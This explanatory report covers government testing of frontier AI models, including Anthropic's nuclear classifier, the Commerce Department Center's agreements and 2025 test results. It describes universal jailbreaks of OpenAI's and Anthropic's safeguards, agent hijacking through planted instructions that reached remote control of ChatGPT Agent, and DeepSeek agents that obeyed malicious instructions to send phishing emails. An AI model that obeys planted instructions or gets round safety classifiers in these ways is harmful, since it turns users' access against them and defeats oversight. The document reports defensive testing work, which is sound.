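Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* (2025) reported that the classifier can "block" concerning conversations, "like those about building nuclear reactors". Anthropic instead described it as an experimental addition that monitors a percentage of Claude traffic and is meant to leave subjects such as reactors alone. Monitoring is also the sensible use of a tool whose flags may be mostly false, since blocking would interrupt an innocent person's conversation with every false flag.

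The classifier monitors only a percentage of traffic, so the published detection rate overstates what it catches in use. If Anthropic checked one conversation in ten, the classifier would have a 9.5% chance of flagging a single dangerous conversation. Over 20 such conversations, the chance of at least one flag would be about 86% if each were independent. They probably aren't, because someone who has found wording that the classifier misses will keep using it.

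Anthropic gave one example of the classifier succeeding in use. Some of its own red-teamers, who did not know the classifier was running, sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts in routine tests, and the classifier flagged them. This is better evidence than the synthetic prompts, because the testers were not writing for the classifier. Still, Anthropic did not report how many such prompts the classifier caught or missed, and it described no case of the classifier finding a real user seeking a weapon, though there may have been none to find. The company also did not say what happens to a user whose conversation still looks dangerous after review. In its monitoring of computer use, it responded to confirmed abuse with warnings and bans.

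### Khlaaf's objection

Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety and is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research institute critical of the AI industry, thinks the classifier guards against very little. She made the objection in October 2025, when Gault (2025) asked in WIRED, in *Anthropic Has a Plan*, whether Anthropic's scheme to keep its AI from building a nuclear weapon would work. She argues that training data limit what a language model can do, so the classifier is moot if Claude's data held no nuclear secrets. The AI Now Institute summarises her view of Anthropic's promise as both a magic trick and "security theater".

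The published test measures how well the classifier sorts questions, and its result doesn't depend on how much the model knows about weapons. If Claude has no dangerous knowledge to share, catching 94.8% of requests for it doesn't stop anyone from building a bomb. NNSA also can't learn much about how weapon secrets leak by probing a model that has none, so an indicator list based on such probing may be less complete than a year's work suggests.

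The weaker part of Khlaaf's argument is the step from "no secrets in the training data" to "no danger". *AI "Born Secret"?*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, recounts how John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government classified the work and made it illegal to distribute, so it is possible to arrive at secret material without having been given any. A paper design is a long way from a weapon, and the episode does not show that Claude could do the same. But the argument depends on a model being unable to reach secret material from public sources, and Phillips did reach it, judging by the government's reaction.

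Anthropic had partly answered this two months earlier, when it justified the classifier by what more capable models might provide in future. It never claimed that Claude held secrets. A company that waited for proof of danger would be building the filter after the model was already in use. This is a reasonable argument for having the classifier, but it doesn't show how much good the classifier did in 2025. NNSA's red-teaming results would help with that, but they are secret.

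A flag can also be useful when the model lacks dangerous knowledge, because someone who spends a week asking Claude how to build a bomb has revealed an intention. Khlaaf's objection does not apply to this use. But the flag's value here depends on what Anthropic does with a confirmed case, and banning the account would mostly send the person elsewhere.

Khlaaf sees more danger in the data AI companies may be given later. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) criticises proposals to use language models to draft licensing documents for nuclear plants, because the companies would need sensitive data on reactor design, fuel or enrichment. Models trained on such data would absorb some of it, and an attacker could extract it. Guerra and Khlaaf also argue that AI companies lack the expertise to classify nuclear secrets or manage their misuse. This is consistent with calling the classifier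 moot in 2025, but it also means that the classifier could matter if the industry got the data it was asking for. On this view, withholding the data is the better safeguard. The indicator list is a small exception, and a fairly safe one because NNSA wrote it to be shared, although anyone who obtained it would learn which questions to avoid.

Guerra and Khlaaf's broader claim, that attackers can always find a way around a model's guardrails, bears more directly on the classifier. Guardrails can still make attacks harder, even if not impossible. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that human red-teamers found 2.2 times fewer serious vulnerabilities per attempt against a classifier designed to be harder to fool with disguised requests than against the two separate classifiers it was compared with. There is no comparable figure for the nuclear classifier, because Anthropic reported no tests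 in which people tried to evade it.

### Knowledge or material

Other specialists disagree about whether expertise is the right thing to guard. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, a 2025 article in *Risk Analysis*, treats the threat as more serious than Khlaaf does. It argues that language models may soon substitute for the skilled people a country has traditionally needed to design a bomb and conceal the work. The article simulates what could happen if AI steadily improved the technology available to proliferators while detection advanced only in steps, and finds growing uncertainty about who might be close to a weapon. The simulation explores the consequences of an assumption and does not test whether current models have the skills. The article also notes that there is relatively little systematic academic research on the question.

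In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation held a series of workshops on the security of civilian nuclear sites. The Forum's summary, *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), reports that the experts consulted saw access to high-quality nuclear material as the main bottleneck for a malicious actor, ahead of hazardous knowledge. OpenAI had used much the same argument to explain why its models' scores did not alarm it. The Forum concludes that it may make more sense to concentrate on testing and strengthening the defences of nuclear facilities than on AI capabilities.

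If the Frontier Model Forum's experts are right, the classifier may be designed to detect the wrong conversations. They named two outcomes as the most severe: theft of nuclear material that could be used in a device, and sabotage that releases radiation. A model could help with either by piecing together scattered public information about a site's layout and suppliers, comparing plans of attack, or writing convincing messages to deceive its staff, and little of that looks nuclear. The Forum observes that knowledge that is harmful in itself is harder to identify in this field than in biology or chemistry. NNSA drew up its indicators to catch conversations about nuclear weapons development, so a thief asking about shift patterns and delivery schedules could well pass as someone in logistics. The list may include some signs of theft or smuggling, but Anthropic did not mention any.

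The Forum's workshops did not cover weapon design, partly because progress in that area requires highly classified information, so the Forum's conclusion does not settle how useful the classifier is for the purpose NNSA intended.

### Use by other developers

Anthropic wanted other developers to adopt the classifier, but none appears to have said publicly that it uses it. In January 2026, five months after the announcement, the Forum published its summary, which linked to Anthropic's work as an example of one possible safeguard. It also mentioned removing certain information from models and restricting what the nuclear industry puts online. The Forum named no company that had adopted the classifier and described substantial uncertainty about which further measures were needed and which industry should take them.

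Another company might be running something similar without announcing it, but adoption is probably harder than Anthropic's spokesperson made it sound. A new adopter would need NNSA's agreement and probably the indicator list. It would have to set its own cut-off, because its users ask different questions from Claude's, and build or buy a second stage to filter out false flags. It would also face the same shortage of real dangerous conversations to test on, and a few hundred synthetic prompts would leave it as unsure of its false-positive rate as Anthropic was.

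## What do developers agree to when they let the Commerce Department test their models?

A developer that signs an agreement with the Commerce Department's Center lets government staff test its major new models before and after release, does research with them, and gets their suggestions for fixes. As far as outsiders can tell, it does not promise to fix anything. OpenAI and Anthropic were the only developers publicly known to have signed by the end of 2025. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026.

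The government has not published the agreements, so outsiders have to piece the terms together. NIST, the laboratory that houses the Center, announced them in two press releases, neither of which included the text, and no copy appears to have been made public elsewhere. The White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had still not released it as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

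### The terms that NIST has described

The first release, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, is dated 29 August 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a separate memorandum that set out how the Institute, the Center's predecessor, would get access to their major new models. The memoranda also provided for joint research on evaluating capabilities and risks and on reducing the risks. NIST said only that the Institute "plans to provide" feedback, in close collaboration with its British counterpart, so the companies may have had no right to it.

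The second release, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, came out on 5 May 2026 (CAISI is the Center). It is the fuller of the two, and the differences are easiest to see side by side:

| | August 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Major new models, before and after release | Models before release, with further assessment afterwards |
| Safeguards | Not mentioned | Developers "frequently" supply models with safeguards reduced or removed |
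| Joint research | How to evaluate capabilities and risks, and how to reduce the risks | How to assess capabilities and improve AI security |
| Feedback | From the Institute, working with its British counterpart | From evaluators across government, through the TRAINS Taskforce |
| Classified testing | Not mentioned | Supported |
| Stated purpose | Safe and trustworthy AI | National security, voluntary improvements to products, and a clear view of international competition |

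A gap in the 2024 column shows only that NIST left the subject out of a press release. OpenAI and Anthropic may well have supplied models without safeguards from the start. Similarly, the British institute's absence from the 2026 column does not show that it had no role, since Anthropic named both governments' testers in its November 2025 report on Claude Opus 4.5.

The word "frequently" suggests that supplying a model without its usual safeguards is common but not required. Companies would least want this version stolen because it does not refuse requests, so their willingness to share it probably depends on how much they trust the Center's security. NIST has not described what the agreements require of the government on security or confidentiality.

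The Center itself leads unclassified evaluations, but a developer that signed with it in 2026 also made classified tests possible, in which officials could compare its model's answers with secret information. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reports that the models "will be tested in classified environments", but NIST wrote only that the agreements support such testing, which is the safer reading.

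The new purpose concerning international competition gives the Center a reason to test models besides finding something to fix. A test of how much a model could help a hacker also measures how good American models are at hacking, and officials can use the same result to compare them with Chinese models. Companies probably don't object to this use.

### Who had signed, and when

The US institute had some information about Anthropic's models before it had an agreement with the company. Alder reported for FedScoop that Britain's institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's June 2024 release and shared the results with its US counterpart under an arrangement between the two. The US institute had its own access two months later.

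Both companies publicly welcomed the memoranda. Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, told Alder that the Institute's expertise would help the company find and reduce risks before widespread deployment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post quoted by SC Magazine that it was important for testing to happen "at the national level". The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, similarly told Nextgov/FCW in 2026 that the Center was the right home for voluntary work and that the federal government should lead the evaluation of frontier models. A company that must undergo some testing would presumably prefer one federal partner to different rules in each state.

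The Trump administration kept the agreements, but the parties renegotiated them to reflect Lutnick's directions and the AI Action Plan, according to NIST's May 2026 release. The Plan appeared on 23 July 2025, so the new versions probably came later, and the memoranda of August 2024 were presumably still in force for at least the first half of 2025. Neither side has given a date for the change. The authorities also did not say what they had renegotiated or which models they had tested, according to the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul's *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech*.

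NIST wrote that its new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI "build on previously announced partnerships" but did not name the partners, and reporters disagreed about who they were. Nextgov/FCW took the sentence to mean that the three companies had renegotiated earlier deals of their own, in which case they would already have been in the channel in some form during 2025. MeriTalk took it to refer to the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. MeriTalk is almost certainly right, because Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes a spokesperson who said that those two partnerships are "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding).

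On that reading, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI and Meta had no publicly known agreement at any point in 2025. They could still have told the Center about a worrying result, but they had made no standing commitment to give it their models.

Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, explained the company's decision to sign in 2026 by saying that the Center had technical, scientific and national-security expertise that complemented Microsoft's own testing, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. Google declined to comment beyond the announcement.

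Meta had not joined when Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that every major American frontier lab was taking part. Seven weeks later, the administration was emailing Meta to press it to submit its most capable models, according to New York Times reporting summarised in Stanciuc (2026), *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI*. An agreement may have been close, judging by the headline of Hale (2026), *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, published the same day. But in August 2026, Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* still listed only the other five companies as the Center's partners. The list also left out Amazon, which trains the Nova models, so the claim about "every major lab" depends partly on which labs count as major.

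### One evaluation, from handover to feedback

The chemists in the earlier example found that a chatbot could help a novice past a difficult step in making a nerve agent. Suppose their company has an agreement with the Center and plans to release the model in a few weeks. NIST's descriptions outline what happens next but leave out many details.

The company first tells the Center that it has a major new model. NIST has not defined "major" or said how long before release the company must give notice. The June 2026 executive order is more specific for companies that choose to take part. It asks them to offer their most capable models to the government for up to 30 days before giving them to "trusted partners", who get a model ahead of the public. According to Jurnalul, OpenAI has confirmed that it supplied GPT-5.5 for national-security testing before launch.

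Next, the company gives the testers access. The simplest way would be to let them send prompts to a model on the company's servers, which would avoid giving the government the weights. Testing in a classified environment can't work that way because officials may not enter secret information into a company's ordinary servers. The model has to run on a classified system, as Claude did when Anthropic and Amazon put it on a top secret system for NNSA. NIST has not said which method the Center normally uses.

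The Center has looked into ways for two parties to run a test without showing each other everything. In March 2026 NIST announced a research collaboration with OpenMined, a nonprofit whose software is meant to meet the security needs of both AI developers and the owners of the test data. The work is meant to inform standards for measuring things like workers' productivity, so it is at most distantly related to weapons testing. Still, a chemist with secret test questions and a company with a secret model face much the same problem.

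The company in the example would also give the Center the version of its model that does not refuse requests, because the Center would want to know what someone could get from the model after bypassing its safeguards.

The Center then assembles its testers, and can draw on the TRAINS Taskforce, which it chairs. NIST set up the taskforce in November 2024, less than a month after Biden's memorandum on AI and national security. The Energy Department brought in ten national laboratories, including the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which announced its membership (PNNL, 2024). The Defense and Homeland Security members included the Pentagon's digital and AI office and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. For a nerve agent, the Center would probably want chemists from the laboratories and people from Homeland Security who know how attackers try to get the ingredients.

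Members are supposed to lend the Taskforce their expertise and technical facilities, develop new tests together, and carry out joint red-teaming and risk assessments. When NIST announced the group, it listed nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks, critical infrastructure, and conventional military capabilities among the group's subjects. That is a wider range than the three examples in Lutnick's task list. Biden had kept nuclear risk out of the Institute's own remit, but the Taskforce could cover it because the Energy Department was a member.

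Other agencies' experts "may participate", so the Center can presumably run some evaluations alone. In this case, its staff could repeat the company's test with different chemists and different ways of disguising the request. If the model's advice seemed to go beyond the open literature, they could ask colleagues with access to classified information whether the advice was correct.

The feedback comes last. According to NIST, evaluators from across the government regularly give it through the Taskforce, but the statement does not make clear whether they speak to the company directly or through the Center. The Center is the more likely route, because the Taskforce consists of government experts and the Center is supposed to be industry's main point of contact. The company might hear that its safeguards fail when a user splits a request into small steps, which its engineers could act on straight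 away. If the important part of the result came from classified testing, the company might hear much less, as Anthropic did from NNSA.

The company then decides whether to delay the release, strengthen the safeguards or go ahead. After the release, the Center can assess the model again. By then the public will have tried many ways of getting around the safeguards, some of them new to the testers.

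### If a developer ignores a finding or withdraws

Nothing in the public terms allows the Center to stop a model's release. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding, and NIST's 2026 announcement refers to "voluntary product improvements". If the company in the example released its chatbot unchanged, it would apparently break no promise to the government.

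A company that ignored a serious finding would, however, have released a model that the government knew to be dangerous. The Center shares what it learns with other agencies, and some of those agencies, like its parent, the Commerce Department, have legal powers that the Center lacks. In June 2026 the Commerce Department temporarily imposed export restrictions that affected Anthropic, after a dispute involving the company's models and the Pentagon, according to Financial Express. A company that ignored a finding would have to wonder whether officials might use powers like these. This pressure is unpredictable, since nobody has said in public which findings would lead to action.

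The Institute was to report to the president each year on whether developers' fixes had worked. Lutnick's task list includes no such report. He may have kept the practice without mentioning it, but no public rule covers what happens after a company declines to act.

Withdrawal looks just as easy on paper. If a company withdrew, the Center would lose early access to its new models and to versions without safeguards. It could still test the models the company sold to the public, much as it tested the Chinese model DeepSeek. But anyone can download DeepSeek's weights and run the model. If an American company's model ran only on the company's servers, the Center would have only an ordinary customer's access, and the model would refuse the same questions it refuses from other customers.

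No signatory is publicly known to have withdrawn, and Anthropic renegotiated its agreement even while it was fighting the Pentagon. Stanciuc describes the reviews as voluntary "at least in name". For now, the political damage from staying out seems to outweigh the drawbacks of taking part. That balance could change if a finding threatened an important release, because the company would then have much more to lose by acting on it.

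### Budget, staff and legal standing

The Center received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's annual budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. This implies a British budget of about $80 million, though Britain has far fewer frontier developers to test.

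By May 2026 the Center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that had not yet been released. That is about two a month since the first memoranda in August 2024. At $10 million a year, the Center had around $17 million to spend over those 20 months, or at most about $420,000 per evaluation if it had done no other work. But it also had to write guidelines and assess foreign models. Taskforce members bring their own experts and facilities, so an evaluation may cost the government more than the Center's budget suggests. NIST has not explained what counts as one evaluation, and several of the 40 may concern the same model.

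The Center has not given a staff number in its announcements, and the Associated Press calls it "tiny". If we assume each employee costs $250,000 a year including overheads, its $10 million budget would pay for at most about 40 people, with nothing left for computing or outside experts.

Hiring testers is difficult. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, told a House hearing in July 2026 that people with the skills to test these models could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted an organisation that could attract talented people for "tours of duty". That might work, but many of the government's testers would then come from the companies whose models they were testing, or hope to work there next.

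Some of the Center's supporters in Congress want to spend much more on it. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored H.R. 9363, a bill that would write the Center into law and give it $20 million a year. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June 2026. Obernolte thinks the Center needs closer to $100 million. He proposed that figure in an amendment but withdrew it because he could not yet tell how much the Center would require. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the amendment. OpenAI, one of the companies the Center tests, has also asked policymakers to give the Center more money and support.

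Without such a law, the Center exists at the executive branch's discretion. Lutnick renamed it and changed its tasks in 2025 without going to Congress, and a later secretary could presumably do the same or close it. If it closed, it would be unclear who was responsible for its agreements unless another agency took them over.

The lack of a statute also makes it easier to change who runs the Center. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported in October that the administration planned to move three senior Center officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the Center about six months earlier, around the time it was concluding the new agreements. In November, two former officials told the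 Associated Press that the administration had asked staff to report informally to a White House office.

Supporters of the change told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the Center more influence and perhaps more money, while critics feared that officials might soften findings to please the industry. The change also matters to developers because they agreed to show their unreleased models to a measurement laboratory and may now be showing them to the president's staff, who also decide how the government treats their companies.

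## What did the 2025 tests find, and what changed as a result?

Government testers found weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's products and safeguards in 2025, and the companies fixed them. The testers also examined how far the companies' models could help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks, but neither the government nor the companies published those results. In the same year, the Center published detailed scores for models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

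The Center's own account of its work with OpenAI and Anthropic is NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), three short paragraphs dated 25 September. It reports that the Center worked with both companies and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) to identify security issues, and that concrete improvements followed. It does not name a product, a weakness or a score, and refers readers to posts that OpenAI and Anthropic published on 12 September. The government has therefore confirmed that testing led to repairs, but nearly all the specifics come from the companies, which were describing flaws in their own products and could choose which ones to mention.

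### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), it can research a question over many steps, operate a web browser, run commands in a terminal and read a user's outside accounts, such as Google Drive. Anyone who takes control of such a system, called an agent, can do much of what its user has allowed it to do.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the Center tested the agent. Early access helped the Center's team understand how the system was built, and they later red-teamed the released version. They found two previously unknown vulnerabilities that, under certain circumstances, could have let a sophisticated attacker remotely control the computers the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user was logged in.

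ChatGPT Agent helped the team look for the flaws. At first, the team thought an attacker could not use them because other protections stood in the way. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, and the combined attack worked about half the time. They reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

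This is the best-documented result of the Center's work with an American developer in 2025, since OpenAI named the product, the finder, the success rate and the time to repair. But it is a security bug that would have harmed the agent's own user, so it is weak evidence of whether the model could help someone attack a third party. The agent's help in finding the flaws is better evidence of that, but OpenAI did not say how much the agent contributed.

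The product also seems to have been released before anyone found the flaws, even though the Center had early access. OpenAI called the July work a preliminary step into a new kind of testing, and the team may have needed more time with the product. OpenAI did not report that anyone had exploited the flaws.

### OpenAI's biological safeguards

UK AISI did the work on biological weapons that OpenAI described in the same post. In May 2025, it began red-teaming OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that get past a model's safeguards for almost any dangerous request.

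OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models without some of the usual guardrails, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off some protections so that the testers could examine others separately. The two teams met about once a week, and the testers submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI changed product settings, corrected the way it enforced its policies, and trained some classifiers further.

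*OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, adds that UK AISI found seven universal attacks on ChatGPT Agent and that OpenAI patched all of them before release. Transformer called this the first case it knew of in which a government body had directly made a model safer. The Center also had early access to the model, but neither OpenAI nor Transformer credits it with finding any of the seven attacks. NIST's notice covers both governments' work in one sentence, which could easily give the impression that the Center found some of them.

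The testers' special access makes the results harder to interpret. OpenAI had turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts, so the testers could keep trying after a real attacker would have lost access, and some of the failures they found would have been much harder for that attacker to reach. By the end, according to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger, and finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques that set off many warnings. Neither body gave before-and-after figures.

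### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company had both institutes test several versions of its constitutional classifiers, some before release and some after. These classifiers detect and block attempts to get dangerous help from Claude, and are separate from the nuclear classifier. The testers gave the classifiers false context for a conversation, disguised harmful text in several ways, and built automated systems that improved a weak attack until it became a universal jailbreak.

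Anthropic patched the first kind of weakness and used the disguised requests to improve detection. In response to one universal jailbreak, it restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness behind the attack. This is the largest change either company attributed to government testing in its September post. In September Anthropic was still using the result of the automated attack to improve its defences.

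Anthropic credits "government red-teamers" throughout its account without saying which country's testers found which weaknesses, so the Center may have found most of them or very few. Unlike OpenAI's account, Anthropic's gives no success rates, so outsiders can't judge how serious the weaknesses were or how much the repairs helped.

The account does explain why Anthropic's engineers could act on the findings. The company gave the testers models at every level of protection, documents on how the safeguards worked, and live classifier scores, and the teams spoke daily at critical times. In nuclear testing, NNSA returns only high-level metrics and guidance, but these testers could show Anthropic the whole attack because it relied mostly on wording to defeat the classifier and involved no weapons secrets.

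### Biological, chemical and cyber tests in the model reports

The September posts describe weaknesses that could let someone get past a model's safeguards. Companies address what the model could then do for an attacker in the reports they publish with new models. The US and British institutes jointly tested Claude Opus 4 before its release in May 2025, as Anthropic reported at the time. The tests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cybersecurity, and the model's ability to act on its own. Anthropic published none of the institutes' results.

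It did promise to send both institutes a minimally redacted copy of its own report on the model's capabilities. This is the clearest case in the 2025 documents of a company handing over its own dangerous-capability findings as well as giving testers access to a model.

The published detail about Claude Opus 4 varies a great deal by danger:

- **Biology.** Anthropic ran many tests of its own, hired outside experts and published most of the results.
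- **Chemistry.** Anthropic ran no specific tests of its own, because it gave priority to biology. It relied on analysis by the two governments' institutes, and it had some safeguards in place.
- **Cyber.** Anthropic published its own scores in detail. Claude Opus 4 solved 22 of 39 problems in Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges. Anthropic judged that neither of its two new models had catastrophic cyber capabilities.

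If the model in the nerve-agent example had been Claude Opus 4, the evidence would have had to come from the institutes or another outside partner rather than from Anthropic's own tests, and the public would not have seen it. For cyber capabilities, Anthropic's safety policy set no formal threshold, so even a worrying result from the Center would not have triggered a particular safeguard under it.

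The governments did not run new pre-release evaluations of Claude Opus 4.1, the update that followed that summer. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* explains that the model was only an incremental improvement and that the earlier assessments remained relevant. The published scores support this. On a 35-problem subset of Cybench, for example, the new model solved 18 problems and the old one 16. Still, the company used its own automated tests to decide that the change was small.

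In its September post, Anthropic wrote that both institutes had tested its classifiers on models "like Claude Opus 4 and 4.1" before deployment. The two statements are compatible if the institutes tested the safeguards around Claude Opus 4.1 but not what the model itself could do. Anthropic did not explain the difference.

OpenAI said less about capabilities. It wrote in September that the Center had evaluated its models for more than a year in "cyber, chemical-biological, and other national security-relevant domains", but it gave no results.

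The national laboratories' role is harder to trace. Neither company's September post nor NIST's notice mentions a laboratory, and OpenAI's 2025 deal with Los Alamos and the other weapons laboratories is no evidence that they tested its models for the Center.

| What the testers examined | Who tested | Published result | Known change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security of ChatGPT Agent | The Center | Two flaws, with an attack that worked about half the time (OpenAI) | Fixed within one business day |
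| OpenAI's biological safeguards | UK AISI | More than a dozen reports (OpenAI) | Changes to settings, enforcement and classifiers |
| Anthropic's classifiers | Both institutes | Kinds of weakness, without rates (Anthropic) | Patches and a restructured safeguard |
| Capabilities of Claude Opus 4 | Both institutes | None | None reported |

### The DeepSeek evaluation

The Center published its evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025, five days after the notice about OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepSeek's R1 model had drawn worldwide attention that January. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) called the report the first comprehensive government assessment comparing DeepSeek with leading American models.

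According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the Center compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), including public ones and others it had built privately with universities and federal agencies. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that the Center ran the downloaded weights itself instead of using the companies' online services.

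The main findings were:

- The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more.
- One American model, which Axios identifies as GPT-5 mini, cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance on 13 benchmarks.
- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.
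- With a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

Several of these findings are ratios, which do not show how large the problem is. An agent that follows malicious instructions 12 times as often as another could be doing so 12% of the time against 1%, or 84% against 7%, and NIST's summary does not give the underlying rates. On cost, if the American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek, then DeepSeek cost about 54% more (1 / 0.65), not 35% more as MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* reports.

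MeriTalk also quotes the Center's caveats that the results were preliminary, that the measurements were "known to have methodological limitations", and that including a model did not imply it was better than any other. Lutnick expressed no such caution in his own statement, which NIST printed with the findings: "The report is clear that American AI dominates".

That statement was easy to criticize. Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* called the evaluation a political hit piece. Hartford makes models without the usual refusals, so he has a stake in the argument, but several of his points are worth considering separately.

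Hartford's main complaint is that the Center blurred the difference between using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to servers in China, and downloading the weights and running them at home, which sends nothing. The distinction is correct, and an article in Just Security that favours restricting Chinese models concedes that people can inspect the weights and run them entirely on American hardware. But none of the findings in NIST's summary depends on data going to China. They concern how the models behave, and a model that follows a hijacker's instructions will do so on any server. He also stresses that the Center presented no evidence of backdoors or spyware. NIST's summary reports none, although looking for them was one of the Center's tasks.

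He is wrong that the Center did not compare DeepSeek with other open models, since gpt-oss is one, but he is right that it left out Llama and Mistral, two other well-known families of open models. He also calls gpt-oss very easy to jailbreak. NIST gave a single figure, 8%, for the American models together, so its results don't show whether he is right. He correctly objects that outsiders can't reproduce results from private benchmarks, but developers also can't train their models on private questions.

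His strongest point is that the Center tested all the models for agreement with Chinese official narratives but not American ones, so the test could detect only a pro-China slant.

CAISI later qualified the jailbreaking result further in its assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, where it wrote that anyone who hosts an open-weight model can circumvent its safeguards, however robust they are. A determined criminal could therefore remove the refusals from any open-weight model, including gpt-oss, so the 94% figure matters most to a business that builds a product on DeepSeek and expects the model to refuse bad requests.

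The 8% figure comes from testing a common technique, so it does not show how well American safeguards hold up against a serious attacker. In the same year, government testers with inside access found universal jailbreaks of Anthropic's and OpenAI's defences, and those results appeared only as descriptions in the companies' posts.

The Center kept publishing on Chinese models. In November 2025, it found that Kimi K2 Thinking matched about 26% of Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese but only 7% in English, according to NIST. In spring 2026, it evaluated DeepSeek's new V4 Pro and reproduced one of the company's published results to rule out errors in its own set-up, according to NIST. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that this time the Chinese model was more cost-efficient than its American rival on five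 of seven benchmarks. That result complicates the claim of American dominance and counts against the suspicion that the Center publishes only what suits the administration.

### Why foreign models got published scores

The Center roughly followed its instructions on where to send each set of results. The White House's AI Action Plan directed it to "publish evaluations" of leading Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship, "as appropriate". Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, reminded Lutnick of this in a letter. By then the Center had reportedly stopped publishing that part of its results. For American models, the 2024 agreements provided for feedback to the companies.

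That explains why the Center published the DeepSeek scores, but not why it kept the American ones private. The Center loses nothing by embarrassing DeepSeek, but if it published damaging scores for OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, it might lose early access to the next ones. The American models it named publicly in 2025, including the four in the DeepSeek comparison, were already on sale. So was the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that its staff used in a separate study of agent hijacking, which NIST described.

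But fear of losing access can't be the whole explanation. In late 2024, the US and British institutes published joint reports on their pre-release tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, evidently without losing either company's cooperation. The practice seems to have lapsed in 2025. Neither side has explained why, but the new administration's priorities may be the reason, or the companies may have become less willing as their models became more capable.

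Security is a good reason to withhold a description of an unrepaired flaw, which would help attackers, or a ranking of models by their usefulness to a poisoner, which would help poisoners choose. It is a weaker reason to withhold a one-line judgment, or a success rate for exploiting a flaw that the company has already repaired, such as the rate OpenAI published.

Politics probably played a part too. The DeepSeek report was useful in Congress, where Representative Darin LaHood hoped it would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, according to Axios. No equivalent audience in the administration wanted a report on the dangers of American models. But UK AISI, which answers to a different government, also left the details to the companies. When it announced the September posts, it said it was pleased the two firms had shared their insights and sent readers to the firms'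 websites.

The DeepSeek report did include evidence about one kind of danger, which is how useful American models might be to a hacker. It found that the best American model solved over 20% more cyber tasks than DeepSeek's. Lutnick presented this finding as proof of American strength.

### What more than 40 evaluations show

The Center counted more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, which shows that testing was regular and that companies kept supplying models, but not how many tests found anything serious. Outsiders can identify about a dozen tests, even counting the studies of Chinese models and tests that only a company has mentioned.

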